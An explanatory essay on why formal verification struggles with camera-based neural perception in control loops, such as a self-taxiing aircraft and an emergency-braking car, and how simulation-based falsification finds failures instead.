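# Learned perception in control loops: why verification tools cannot yet cover it, and what falsification can do instead

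## The loop from camera to controller, and two ways to analyse it

A learning-enabled cyber-physical system is a machine that acts in the physical world and is controlled by software with at least one part trained from data instead of written by hand. Examples include driver-assistance systems, drones and some experimental aircraft. The trained part is often a perception component, which is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a number or label that the rest of the software uses, such as the distance to the car ahead.

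How much an error by such a network matters depends on what the machine is doing at the time. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a fast drone, for which the same misreading is far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway. Safety analysis therefore has to take in the whole closed loop, the cycle in which the state of the machine determines the image, the image determines the control action, and the action determines the next state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the cycle as

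x(k+1) = D(x(k), C(P(x(k), e(k))))

In the equation, the state x(k) is the few numbers that describe the machine's position and motion at step k. The environment e(k) is everything else that affects the image, such as daylight, cloud, skid marks and the paintwork of the car in front. The camera P turns both into an image. The controller C turns the image into a command, and the dynamics D, the physics of the machine, turn the old state and the command into the new state.

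The perception component sits inside C. In many designs, a trained network in C estimates part of the state, and a short conventional formula then computes the command from that estimate. Chakraborty and Bansal's framework also allows C to be a single network that maps the image directly to the command.

### The taxiing aircraft

Much of the research tests its methods on an aircraft that steers itself along the centreline of a taxiway. The original is an experimental Boeing system. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position from a picture of the taxiway, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) set up a version in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a Cessna 208B rolling at 5 m/s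 along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Several later studies kept that setting but trained other networks for it, so the name TaxiNet now refers to more than one network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) still used the system as a case study, alongside a model race car.

In Julian and colleagues' version, a camera on the right wing takes one 200-by-360-pixel colour picture a second. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. Each new pixel is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in its patch. The software then shifts the overall brightness to a fixed level, which makes the network less sensitive to changing light. The network has only 32 internal units and outputs two estimates.

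Those two quantities are also the state. The crosstrack position p is the distance from the centreline in metres, with a sign for the side, and the heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. Cai and colleagues give the dynamics as

p(k+1) = p(k) + vΔt sin θ(k)

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + (v/L)Δt tan φ(k)

where v is the speed (5 m/s), L the distance between front and back wheels (5 m), Δt the time step (0.05 s) and φ the steering angle. The controller sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the network's estimates of p and θ and not the true values. The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line.

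*SAVER* (2024), which describes a toolbox for probabilistic verification, starts the aircraft 5 m off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. From there, if the network's estimates are exact, the steering angle is −0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10 = −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees. The law makes sense only in degrees, the unit Chakraborty and Bansal use for the heading error. With the heading in radians, it would give about −3.8 radians, more than half a full turn of the nosewheel.

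The controller runs once a second, so the aircraft holds the steering angle of −8.1 degrees for twenty updates of the dynamics. The tangent of −8.1 degrees is −0.142 and v/L is 1 per second, so over that second the nose swings by 0.142 radians, or 8.2 degrees in the units the steering law uses. The heading error falls from 10 to 1.8 degrees. Meanwhile, the aircraft drifts from 5 m to about 5.5 m from the centreline, because its nose still points away from it. The next steering command, −4.9 degrees, turns the nose past the direction of the centreline, and the aircraft begins to close in.

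By the same arithmetic, an error of one metre in the estimate of p changes the steering by 0.74 degrees, and an error of one degree in the estimate of θ changes it by 0.44 degrees. If the network always estimated the aircraft's position as 2 m further to one side than it was, the aircraft would settle 2 m from the true centreline, where the estimate was zero, even though the control law was working as designed.

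Whether 2 m is a failure depends on the property under test, which differs between studies. Julian and colleagues count a failure when the aircraft is more than 10 m from the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses an industrial partner's limits of 8 m for position and 35 degrees for heading. Boeing's main requirement in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) was 1.5 m, so an aircraft with the constant 2 m error would fail that test but pass the other two.

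### The braking car

The other common test case is a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary obstacle. Its state is the distance d to the obstacle and the car's speed v. In Cai and colleagues' version, each step reduces d by vΔt and v by the deceleration times Δt, again with Δt = 0.05 s. The controller estimates the distance from the image, then computes a braking force from that estimate and the speed. It receives the speed directly, but the loop equation omits this input.

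In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017), the network has a smaller role. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that range, the car relies on a camera and an image classifier that outputs only "obstacle" or "no obstacle". A detection puts the braking system into its warning mode. A wrong label therefore matters only beyond 30 m, where it can leave the car too little time to stop. The two braking systems have the same state and purpose, but their perception components can fail in different ways.

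### Proving for all, searching for one

Verification means proving that a property holds for every behaviour of a stated model. For the loop above, the claim is that for any starting state in a given set and any sequence of environments e(0), e(1), ..., the state never enters the unsafe set, for instance the positions 10 m or more from the centreline. Falsification is the search for a counterexample, which is a starting state and a sequence of environments that make the system violate the property. In the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues class falsification with the methods that sample runs, and reachability analysis, the usual route to a proof, with the formal methods.

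A proof covers infinitely many runs, but it holds only for the starting states, environments, length of time and dynamics in the model. A counterexample refutes a claim about all runs with a single bad one, which an engineer can replay to see what went wrong. Like a proof, it applies only to the model or simulator in which the search ran, and it doesn't show how often such runs occur.

We can conclude much less when a search or a proof attempt fails. Dreossi and colleagues' procedure continues until it finds a counterexample or runs out of resources. If it finds none, we know only that the runs it tried were safe. Because of how the verification tools compute, a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe either.

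Most verification tools work with the reachable set, which contains all states the system can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. With a camera in the loop, that includes every state that any permitted sequence of environments could produce. If the reachable sets up to the time limit never overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe for that long. Exact reachable sets are rarely computable for a loop with a neural network, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the reachable set doesn't either.

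We can picture the aircraft's state space as a grid, with position along one axis, heading along the other, and one shaded cell as the starting set. After one step, the exact reachable set is a small curved shape. The tool encloses this shape in a rectangle, shades every cell the rectangle touches, and starts again from those cells. In an illustration by Cai and colleagues, two steps shade nine cells, while the exact set covers an area of less than three.

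Part of that growth comes from treating linked quantities as if they were independent. If the aircraft with perfect estimates starts at 5 to 5.2 m with a heading error of 10 to 10.5 degrees, its steering angle lies between −8.5 and −8.1 degrees. A tool that keeps only this range must allow the smallest heading error to occur with the sharpest turn and the largest with the gentlest, so it bounds the heading one second later between 1.5 and 2.3 degrees. The control law never produces those pairings because it steers more sharply when the heading error is larger. The true range is 1.7 to 2.1 degrees, about half as wide.

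If the shaded region touches the unsafe set after some number of steps, the result is inconclusive. The overlap may contain a state that the aircraft can really reach, or it may consist entirely of the surplus that the rectangles and cells added. An analyst can repeat the computation with a finer grid or a tighter enclosure, or use falsification, which means looking for an actual run that enters the unsafe set.

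### A property with a number attached

Both methods need the property in a form that a program can evaluate. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, and the requirement on Dreossi and colleagues' braking car is a short example:

G(¬(dist(t) ≤ 0))

G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", so the formula requires the distance to the obstacle to always be positive. Each simulator run either satisfies or violates it.

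A yes-or-no result gives a search little guidance, because a run that stops just short of the obstacle gets the same result as one that stops 30 m away. Signal temporal logic therefore also assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the value measures by how much. This formula covers every moment of the run, so its robustness value is the smallest distance to the obstacle along the run. If the distance falls from 40 m to 22, 9 and then 3 m, and the car stops there, the value is 3. If the distance ends at −2 m, the simulated car has passed through the obstacle's position and the value is −2.

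Dreossi and colleagues report a value of −24.60 for a run that starts at 25 mph with a gap of 40 m and a misclassified picture, and 9.93 for one that starts at 28 mph with a gap of 50 m. (The rule they print for the basic comparison has its sign reversed, but their text uses the convention given here.) For the aircraft, with a limit of 10 m, the value is the smallest margin during the run, where the margin is 10 m minus the distance from the centreline. In the worked run above, where every estimate is exact, the aircraft gets at most about 5.6 m from the centreline, so the value is about 4.4. Falsification tools search for starting states and inputs that make this value negative.

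In machine learning, "robustness" also means that small changes to an image do not change a network's output much. A temporal logic robustness value describes a run of the whole system, and it can be negative even when the network is robust in the machine learning sense.

### Controllers that take the state directly

The cell-by-cell procedure already works when the controller's input is the state itself. The tool divides the state space into cells and uses a network verifier to find the range of possible commands for each cell. A network verifier is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs. The tool combines that range with the dynamics, shades the cells that the result touches, and repeats. Once a step leaves the shaded region unchanged, the result holds for all later times. The boxes stay small and the bounds stay tight when the network has only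 two or three inputs.

According to Julian and colleagues, this kind of closed-loop verification requires a network input with few dimensions and an adequate model of the environment. Cai and colleagues report that the networks in the 2023 round of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools, were also small, generally with a few dozen neurons and at most six layers. Most conventional tools for such loops, including those that took part, could not handle convolutional layers, the standard building block of networks that process images.

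## The argument that learned perception puts the loop beyond proof

Better software could add the missing support for convolutional layers. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) described a more basic difficulty. A verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They argued that all three are hard to supply for a car that uses a neural network to perceive the road, and that parts of them may be impossible to supply. A later version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in Communications of the ACM in July 2022.

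Dreossi and colleagues, a group that includes Seshia, drew the bluntest conclusion, writing that "one cannot expect to prove system correctness" for the systems they consider. Those systems can have highly nonlinear physics and components whose inner workings the analyst cannot see, so cameras are only part of the reason. Their conclusion is a practical judgement, not a theorem. Seshia and his co-authors come closer to a theorem when they say that many of the underlying problems are probably undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer yes or no correctly in every case. That would rule out a tool that settles every system, but not a proof about one particular aircraft.

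### What the network should do

The braking car's network should output 5 when the obstacle is 5 m away, but it is hard to specify which inputs this requirement covers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a specification that begins "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". These images vary with the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and no known formula picks them out from all possible arrays of pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for the taxiing aircraft, where a specification would have to define every array of pixels that looks like a runway.

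Ordinary software rarely has this problem. A specification for a sorting program covers all lists, and any list is a legitimate input. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, asks what "for all" should range over when the program is a trained model. It can't range over all conceivable data, because engineers build the model to work only on data that the real world produces. Someone therefore has to describe data that nobody has seen yet, and Wing suspects that this description would rest on the same assumptions as the model. If the training pictures contain no snow because nobody thought of snow, the specification will probably omit it too, and the proof will succeed without covering snow.

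The right output can also depend on the job. In Wing's example, a network that recognises cars should ignore a dent in a door on the road but notice it in quality control at a car factory. Sometimes no right output exists. In thick fog, a car 5 m ahead and a car 50 m ahead can produce the same grey picture, so no function of the picture can return the correct distance in both cases.

Dreossi and colleagues call the verification of machine learning components "somewhat ill-posed", partly because researchers do not agree on what it means for such a component to be correct. As recently as 2026, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* made a similar complaint, that safety analysis of systems with learned modules is hard because the modules lack specifications.

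### From states to images

A proof about the loop needs a mathematical description of the camera P and a list of everything the environment e can be. We have neither for a real camera outdoors.

Analysts have verified software in unknown environments before. A device driver, the program an operating system uses to communicate with hardware, has a well-defined interface to the rest of the machine. The analyst can allow any input through that interface, including inputs that never occur in practice, and the driver often still passes. Seshia and colleagues give two reasons why this approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter. And if the analyst allows too wide a range of behavior, the tool reports so many failures that could never happen that its results become useless.

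Tools that verify physical systems avoid the problem by assuming that perception has already happened. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt et al., 2020) describes a typical proof about a ground robot, which assumes that the positions of all relevant obstacles are known, at least to within some error. The proof also assumes a complete model of how every other vehicle or person decides what to do, and a model of motion accurate enough to predict the effects. A camera undermines the first assumption, because a network now estimates the position of a stop sign.

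A flight or driving simulator maps states to images, but not in a form a verifier can use. Chakraborty and Bansal's simulator returns one image for each state they query. A proof must also cover the states in between, which requires a formula or a network small enough to bound. For simple scenes, researchers can write down the camera's geometry exactly. Cai and colleagues consider such geometric models inapplicable to complex scenes, and Katz and colleagues make a similar point about exact mappings from state to input. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) relaxes this requirement somewhat, but its method still needs access to the underlying state and scenes that divide into separate objects, so it suits simulation better than real streets.

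Of the obstacles Seshia and colleagues listed, modelling the environment remains the strongest. They put it first, and ten years later Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still name it as the main one in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*.

### The number of possible images

The argument that sounds most conclusive is a count. Dreossi and colleagues consider a colour camera with 1000 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values and each value has 256 levels, so the camera could deliver

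256^(1000 × 600 × 3) = 256^1,800,000

different pictures, a number with about 4.3 million digits.

Shrinking the image doesn't help much if the tool has to divide the input space into cells, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues divide position and heading into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells. The shrunken taxiway image has 128 pixels, so a grid that only separates dark from bright in each pixel would have 2^128 cells, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion cells a second, a computer would need about 10^22 years to visit them all.

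These numbers rule out checking pictures or cells one at a time, but network verifiers compute bounds for a whole set of pictures at once. Suppose each of the 128 pixels lies between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one unit of the network computes their average. The average must then also lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One pass over the pixels gives both bounds, although the box of permitted images has 2^128 corners and infinitely many points inside. If the unit computes a weighted sum, the verifier finds the minimum by taking the low end of each pixel with a positive weight and the high end of each pixel with a negative one, and finds the maximum by doing the reverse. It then passes the resulting range to the next layer.

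Similarly, Akinwande and colleagues compute bounds for a braking controller whose input has 1,025 entries, one for each pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image and one for the speed. The input to their colour version has 3,073 entries. The bounds can be loose, and tightening them can take a lot of computation, but the number of possible images does not by itself rule out a proof. The interval of positions from 5 to 5.2 m also contains infinitely many points, and the tools for state-based controllers handle it easily.

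The count does not describe the shape of the set. Chakraborty and Bansal note that not every 256-by-256 array of colour values is a valid picture of the real world, so the analyst needs a set that excludes the invalid ones. According to Katz and colleagues, network verifiers take convex polytopes as input. These are regions with flat faces and no dents, so any blend of two images in such a region is also in it.

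If one picture has the centreline on the left and another has it on the right, their average shows two faint centrelines. No camera on a taxiway with a single line would take that picture, yet any convex set that contains the first two must contain it. A box lets in even more unrealistic pictures. If the pictures range from noon to dusk and the markings can fall anywhere, each pixel may be nearly black or nearly white, so the smallest box around them contains nearly every array of that size, including random static. For almost any position, some input in that box will probably make the network output it. The verifier then has to allow almost any steering angle, and the shaded region spreads until it covers the runway.

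An analyst could instead use many small polytopes, each fitted closely around images that occur. But placing them requires a description of the possible images, which we do not have. So the count is an argument against proof only because we lack a model of the environment.

### Average error and the path of the aircraft

Even a network that is nearly always right can cause a failure, because the effect of an error depends on where in the loop it occurs. The taxiing aircraft is a simple enough example to work through by hand.

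The earlier example, in which a constant misreading of 2 m left the aircraft 2 m from the centreline, follows from a general rule. If the network reports p + b whenever the aircraft is at p, and reads the heading correctly, the steering law becomes

φ = −0.74(p + b) − 0.44θ

The aircraft has settled when p and θ stop changing. The position p is constant only if sin θ = 0, which means the nose is parallel to the line and θ = 0. The heading θ is constant only if tan φ = 0, so φ = 0 as well. This leaves −0.74(p + b) = 0, so p = −b. Since b enters the equations only through the sum p + b, the aircraft approaches −b exactly as an aircraft with perfect estimates approaches the centreline.

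A constant misreading c of the heading, in degrees, also shifts the aircraft sideways. Setting φ = 0 now gives p = −b − (0.44/0.74)c. A network that reads every position correctly but misreads every heading by a constant 5 degrees would leave the aircraft about 3 m from the line.

Suppose a different network is exact everywhere except beyond 8 m on one side, where it gets the sign of the position wrong. An aircraft at p = 9 m with its nose parallel to the line should steer −6.7 degrees, towards the centre. The network outputs −9 m, so the controller steers +6.7 degrees, away from the centre. A second later the aircraft is at 9.3 m and its nose points 6.7 degrees outwards. The next command is +3.9 degrees, again in the wrong direction, and by the end of the following second the aircraft has passed the 10 m limit.

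Of these two networks, the worse one has the lower average error. If one test picture in a thousand comes from the strip, where its misreading is about 18 m, twice the true distance, its average position error over the whole test set is 0.018 m. The other network, with a constant misreading of 0.5 m, has an average error 28 times as large, yet its aircraft comes to rest half a metre from the line, inside even Boeing's limit of 1.5 m.

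Better testing would catch this fault. If the test pictures covered all positions from −10 to 10 m evenly, a tenth of them would come from the strip and the average error would jump to 1.8 m. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 states evenly in position and heading to train their image generator. Even coverage is easy with two state variables, but nobody knows how to achieve it for environments, and the sign error might occur only when low sun falls on a particular skid mark.

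The strip is invented, but Chakraborty and Bansal found a milder version of the pattern in a trained taxiing network. They computed the starting states from which the simulated aircraft would leave the runway, once with the network and once with perfect estimates. Using the network added unsafe states mainly near the two edges. When the aircraft is close to an edge and its nose points away from the centre, the camera sees only a small part of the runway, and the network's errors are unusually large.

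### Certificates for single images

Most verification research on image networks has worked on a narrower problem that does not require describing all images. Starting from one recorded picture, the verifier proves that no change smaller than ε can move the network's output by more than a stated amount, or change its label. Repeating this for thousands of pictures produces thousands of certificates, but together they do not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, because each covers only images within ε of its recorded picture.

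A certificate shows that a network's output is stable when the picture changes, but the aircraft's trajectory depends on whether that output is correct. A network that outputs zero position and zero heading for every picture earns a perfect certificate for changes of any size, yet the controller never steers. An aircraft that starts 5 m from the line with its nose 10 degrees outwards rolls straight on and passes 10 m in just under six seconds. The network with the sign error could also hold excellent certificates inside its strip.

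The certificates also cover only small neighbourhoods around recorded pictures, whereas a run produces new pictures, each of which depends on where the previous command sent the aircraft. Katz and colleagues point out that small-noise analysis leaves out skid marks and changes in lighting. Widening the neighbourhoods to include them doesn't work well. In their measure of the distance between images, turning one pixel from white to black counts as 1. A shadow that darkens 32 of the 128 pixels by 0.3 is then at a distance of 0.3 × √32, or about 1.7, while turning two white centreline pixels black gives a distance of √2, or about 1.4. A certificate wide enough to cover the shadow would therefore also have to hold when part of the centreline has disappeared, which is an unreasonable requirement for an image of 8 by 16 pixels.

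Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, describe such certificates as "disembodied" from the control system that uses the predictions. They argue that requiring the label never to change can be too strict, because many wrong labels do no harm. If a car's network mistakes a sunny day for a rainy one, the car merely drives more cautiously. Mistaking a rainy day for a sunny one can be dangerous, and so can some numerical errors that look small.

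Their own method does connect the two sides. A network estimates the grip of the road from a camera picture, and the certificate gives an interval of estimates that an attacker could cause by altering the picture. That interval is the input to a robust controller, which keeps the car stable for every value in it. The interval must contain the true grip, and Yang and colleagues have to assume that it does. Their theorem for numerical estimates supposes that the smoothed network's estimate for the unaltered picture is within a known distance β of the truth. Certification against small changes cannot provide β, because β bounds the error on every picture the car will meet, which is the specification that nobody can write down.

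Fulton and colleagues describe a similar split between verification tools. Verifiers for image networks can handle very large inputs, but they do not account for time. Verifiers for physical systems handle time well, typically on models with 10 to 15 differential equations that refer directly to positions and speeds.

### Moving the specification to the whole system

The essay that raised the specification problem also contains the earliest reply to it. Seshia and colleagues suggest that the analyst may not need to specify the network at all and can instead specify the behaviour of the whole car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every other object while it moves. Dreossi and colleagues use such a property in their introductory example, where the car must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle ahead.

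This removes most of the difficulty over what counts as correct. Nobody has to decide which distance the network should report in fog, or whether a dent should change its output. A misreading matters only if it leads to a violation, so mistaking sun for rain needs no special treatment. This also ranks the two taxiing networks correctly. With a limit of 10 m, the network that always misreads by half a metre passes from any start near the line, and the one with the sign error fails from a start at 9 m.

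The environment problem remains. The property mentions only the distance between two objects, but a proof must establish it for every sequence of images the camera might deliver. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers work out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee the property, and have the car monitor those assumptions as it drives. By their own account, this had worked only in simple cases. Researchers have also kept trying to describe the learned component itself, but according to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), stochastic and neural-network descriptions offer no complete solution.

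Fulton and colleagues nevertheless call pessimism about formal methods "premature", partly because a purely statistical argument for a self-driving car's safety would need an unrealistic amount of driving. Even a slight modification of the car would mean starting again.

Falsification can test the system-level property directly. A simulator can render the images for each run the search tries, so falsification doesn't need the set of all possible images.

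## Searching for failures: how falsification handles a perception component

A falsification tool looks for a counterexample by minimising the robustness value. After each simulator run, it usually uses the values it has seen so far to choose the next starting state and inputs, until a value comes out negative or its budget runs out. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the problem as

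minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over all permitted x₀ and u

Here x₀ is the starting state, u the inputs over time, M the simulator, φ the requirement and ρ the robustness value.

The running example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission and no camera. The car starts at rest and must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tool sets seven throttle levels and three brake levels, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and interpolates between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness value is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the value is about −0.2, which makes this run a counterexample.

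Because 0.4 is close to zero, it makes sense to try similar inputs next. But the robustness function is hard to minimise. Taking minima and maxima over time gives it kinks and local low points, and the simulator provides no formula to differentiate. Established tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo therefore use methods that need only the function's values. Even these methods get little guidance where the value is flat, and a classifier in the loop creates flat regions. If a change to the image leaves the label at "no obstacle", the car moves exactly as before and the robustness value does not change.

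### Scene parameters instead of pixels

With a camera, the inputs also include pictures. In the taxiing set-up of Julian and colleagues, a 30-second run contains 30 colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, so a search over pixels would have to choose 6.48 million numbers instead of ten. Nearly every choice would produce static that no camera would record. The pictures also need not match the state, so the tool could show the car an empty road when the obstacle is right in front of it. Such a run can easily end in a collision, but an engineer learns nothing from it.

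Searching over pixels takes little computation if we care only about the network. Anyone with access to the network's internals can compute how to change each pixel to push the output towards a wrong label, and changes too small to see are often enough. But these changes don't correspond to anything on the road. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) adds that closed-loop systems tolerate some errors by design, so an attack that fools one network may not have the same effect on the whole vehicle.

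The alternative is to search over descriptions of scenes and use a program to draw the pictures. Dreossi and colleagues start from a two-lane desert road with one car on it and describe each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera and the brightness. The setting (0, 0, 0) puts the car on the left, close by and in dim light, while (1, 1, 1) puts it on the right, far away and in bright light. Every setting gives a recognisable road scene, and the program can label it correctly because it placed the car.

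A thousand samples can cover every combination of ten levels for each of the three parameters. With six parameters, they can cover only about three levels each, so the list of parameters has to stay short. The search also can't find failures that depend on conditions the three parameters don't describe, such as snow on the road.

### Finding out where perception matters

Dreossi and colleagues narrow the search further, to the starting conditions from which a wrong label could do harm. They find these conditions without any pictures, using two altered versions of the system, one with a classifier that is always right and one with a classifier that is always wrong.

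Suppose a car brakes at a constant 2.5 m/s² from the moment it notices an obstacle. Its camera can notice the obstacle at any distance, and its radar notices it at 30 m. At speed v, the car needs v²/5 metres to stop. Consider three starts, all 50 m from the obstacle:

- At 10 m/s the car needs 20 m. It stops in time even if the camera never works.
- At 15 m/s it needs 45 m. It stops if the camera notices the obstacle at once and crashes if it has to wait for the radar.
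- At 18 m/s it needs about 65 m and crashes even with a perfect camera.

The outcome depends on the classifier only at 15 m/s. This start is in the region of uncertainty, the set of starting conditions under which the system is safe if perception is right and unsafe if it is wrong. For starts at 50 m, the region covers speeds from about 12.2 to 15.8 m/s. In general, the region is U⁺ minus U⁻, where U⁺ is the set of starts that satisfy the requirement with perfect perception and U⁻ is the set that satisfy it with perception that is always wrong.

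A second program, which Dreossi and colleagues call the machine learning analyser, then looks for misclassifications inside the region. It translates each start into scene parameters. A start at 50 m, for instance, fixes how far away the car must appear in the picture but leaves its sideways position and the brightness open. The analyser draws scenes with different values of the open parameters and passes them to the network without simulating any motion, which takes much less computation than a full run for each scene.

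The analyser can use a Halton sequence to spread its samples evenly. In base 2, each sample comes from writing its position in the sequence in binary, reversing the digits and putting them after the point. Positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 (1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary) become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. New points keep falling into the gaps between earlier ones, whereas random points tend to cluster. The analyser also fits a simple interpolated function to the network's outputs, which shows where in the scene space the errors lie.

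Finally, the falsifier runs the complete system, with the actual network, from the starts that correspond to misclassified scenes. If one of these runs violates the requirement, it is a counterexample for the real design and not just for one of the two altered versions. If none does, the tools update the region and repeat the process. The method also reports starts like the one at 18 m/s, where the system fails even with perfect perception, because those are design faults too.

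### The braking study

The main case study uses the braking car described earlier, which relies on its classifier only beyond 30 m. The car starts up to 60 m from a stationary vehicle, at up to 40 mph. Dreossi and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet dates from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how often a current network would miss a car. The procedure requires only the network's outputs, so it would apply to a newer network in the same way.

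The analyser sampled 1,000 scenes. Inception-v3 recognised the car more often than AlexNet. AlexNet did worse when the car was in the middle of the road than when it was in one of the lanes, and Dreossi and colleagues suspect that it had been trained on too few pictures of cars in the middle of the road. The approximation error of the interpolated functions, measured as disagreement with each network on 300 random test scenes, was 8.7% for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3.

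The map of AlexNet's errors suggested dim scenes with the car near the middle of the road. The full simulation, with brightness at 0.2 throughout, gave these results:

| Starting speed and distance | Sideways position of the car in the picture | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 1.0 (right) | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 |
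| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.0 (left) | 12.41 |

The two pairs are the most convincing part of the study. Speed, distance and brightness are the same within each pair, so the position of the other car in the picture determines whether the result is a collision or a safe stop.

Other candidates were harmless. The starts at (28 mph, 50 m), (24 mph, 35 m) and (25 mph, 45 m) gave 9.93, 7.40 and 7.67. Dreossi and colleagues mark them as "benign" misclassifications but don't explain why the car stopped in time. Perhaps the network recognised the obstacle in a later picture.

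The negative values look suspiciously large. A value of −24.60 means the simulated car ended up 24.6 m beyond the obstacle's position. Yet a car still doing 25 mph when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 m can stop with a steady deceleration of about 2.1 m/s², which is gentle braking. The crash therefore probably depends on how the simulated controller brakes as well as on the missed detection. It is still a failure of the system under test, but better perception may not be the only way to fix it.

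With Inception-v3, by contrast, the analyser found one isolated error among correctly classified scenes, with the car at a distance of 4.88 m. The system does not use the classifier's output at that range, and the simulated car crashes from there at any speed between 4 and 40 mph, even with perfect perception. The error therefore adds no failures, although a test of the network alone would have counted it like any other mistake.

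In a second study, Dreossi and colleagues searched for failures directly in a driving simulator, without using the two altered versions. They trained a small network on about 800 road pictures to detect cows, and it classified 95% of the validation pictures correctly. The search varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 m, its rotation and the strength of the red in the picture. It found a cluster of misclassified scenes and one isolated error. Most of the misclassified images led to a collision when the researchers ran the full simulation.

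### VerifAI, Scenic and the taxiing aircraft

For the desert road, Dreossi and colleagues had to define the link between scene parameters and pictures by hand. VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont, Seshia and others published in 2019, offers this kind of search for any system with a suitable simulator. The user specifies the scene parameters and the requirement. VerifAI picks settings, runs them in the simulator, and stores each setting with its robustness value in a table. It can choose the settings at random, from a Halton sequence, or with an optimiser that uses the results of earlier runs.

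Users can describe the scenes with Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a family of scenes and how likely each one is. A program might sample the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution and let VerifAI's optimiser choose the distance between them.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, by Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, applied both tools to Boeing's TaxiNet. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without saying which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect gaps. They later trained their own version with Boeing's settings. It behaved qualitatively the same, and all their published figures come from it.

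The six search parameters were the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Runs lasted 30 seconds and began up to 8 m from the centreline. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline, Boeing's limit, in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

Failures were so common that the researchers did not need an optimiser to find them. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the steering law was not at fault.

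Plots of the robustness value against each parameter pointed to several causes. The network did badly in dim early-morning light. Its performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright and sharp. The aircraft veered off completely between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings.

On those afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. Fremont and colleagues tested whether the shadow caused the erratic behaviour by repeating the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the behaviour disappeared. No scene parameter controlled the shadow directly. The search found the problem because it varied the time of day and the clouds, and the simulator computed where the shadow fell. A good simulator can therefore expose causes that nobody thought to include as parameters,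 as long as one of the parameters affects them.

The researchers then retrained the network three times on new pictures, with the training set kept at its original size:

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton-sampled scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures from weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

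Most of the improvement came from a more varied training set, not from the counterexamples themselves. Adding pictures taken around the crossing and at the start of the runway helped at the crossing, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there. Elsewhere on the runway, the network trained with these pictures did worse than the other two retrained versions.

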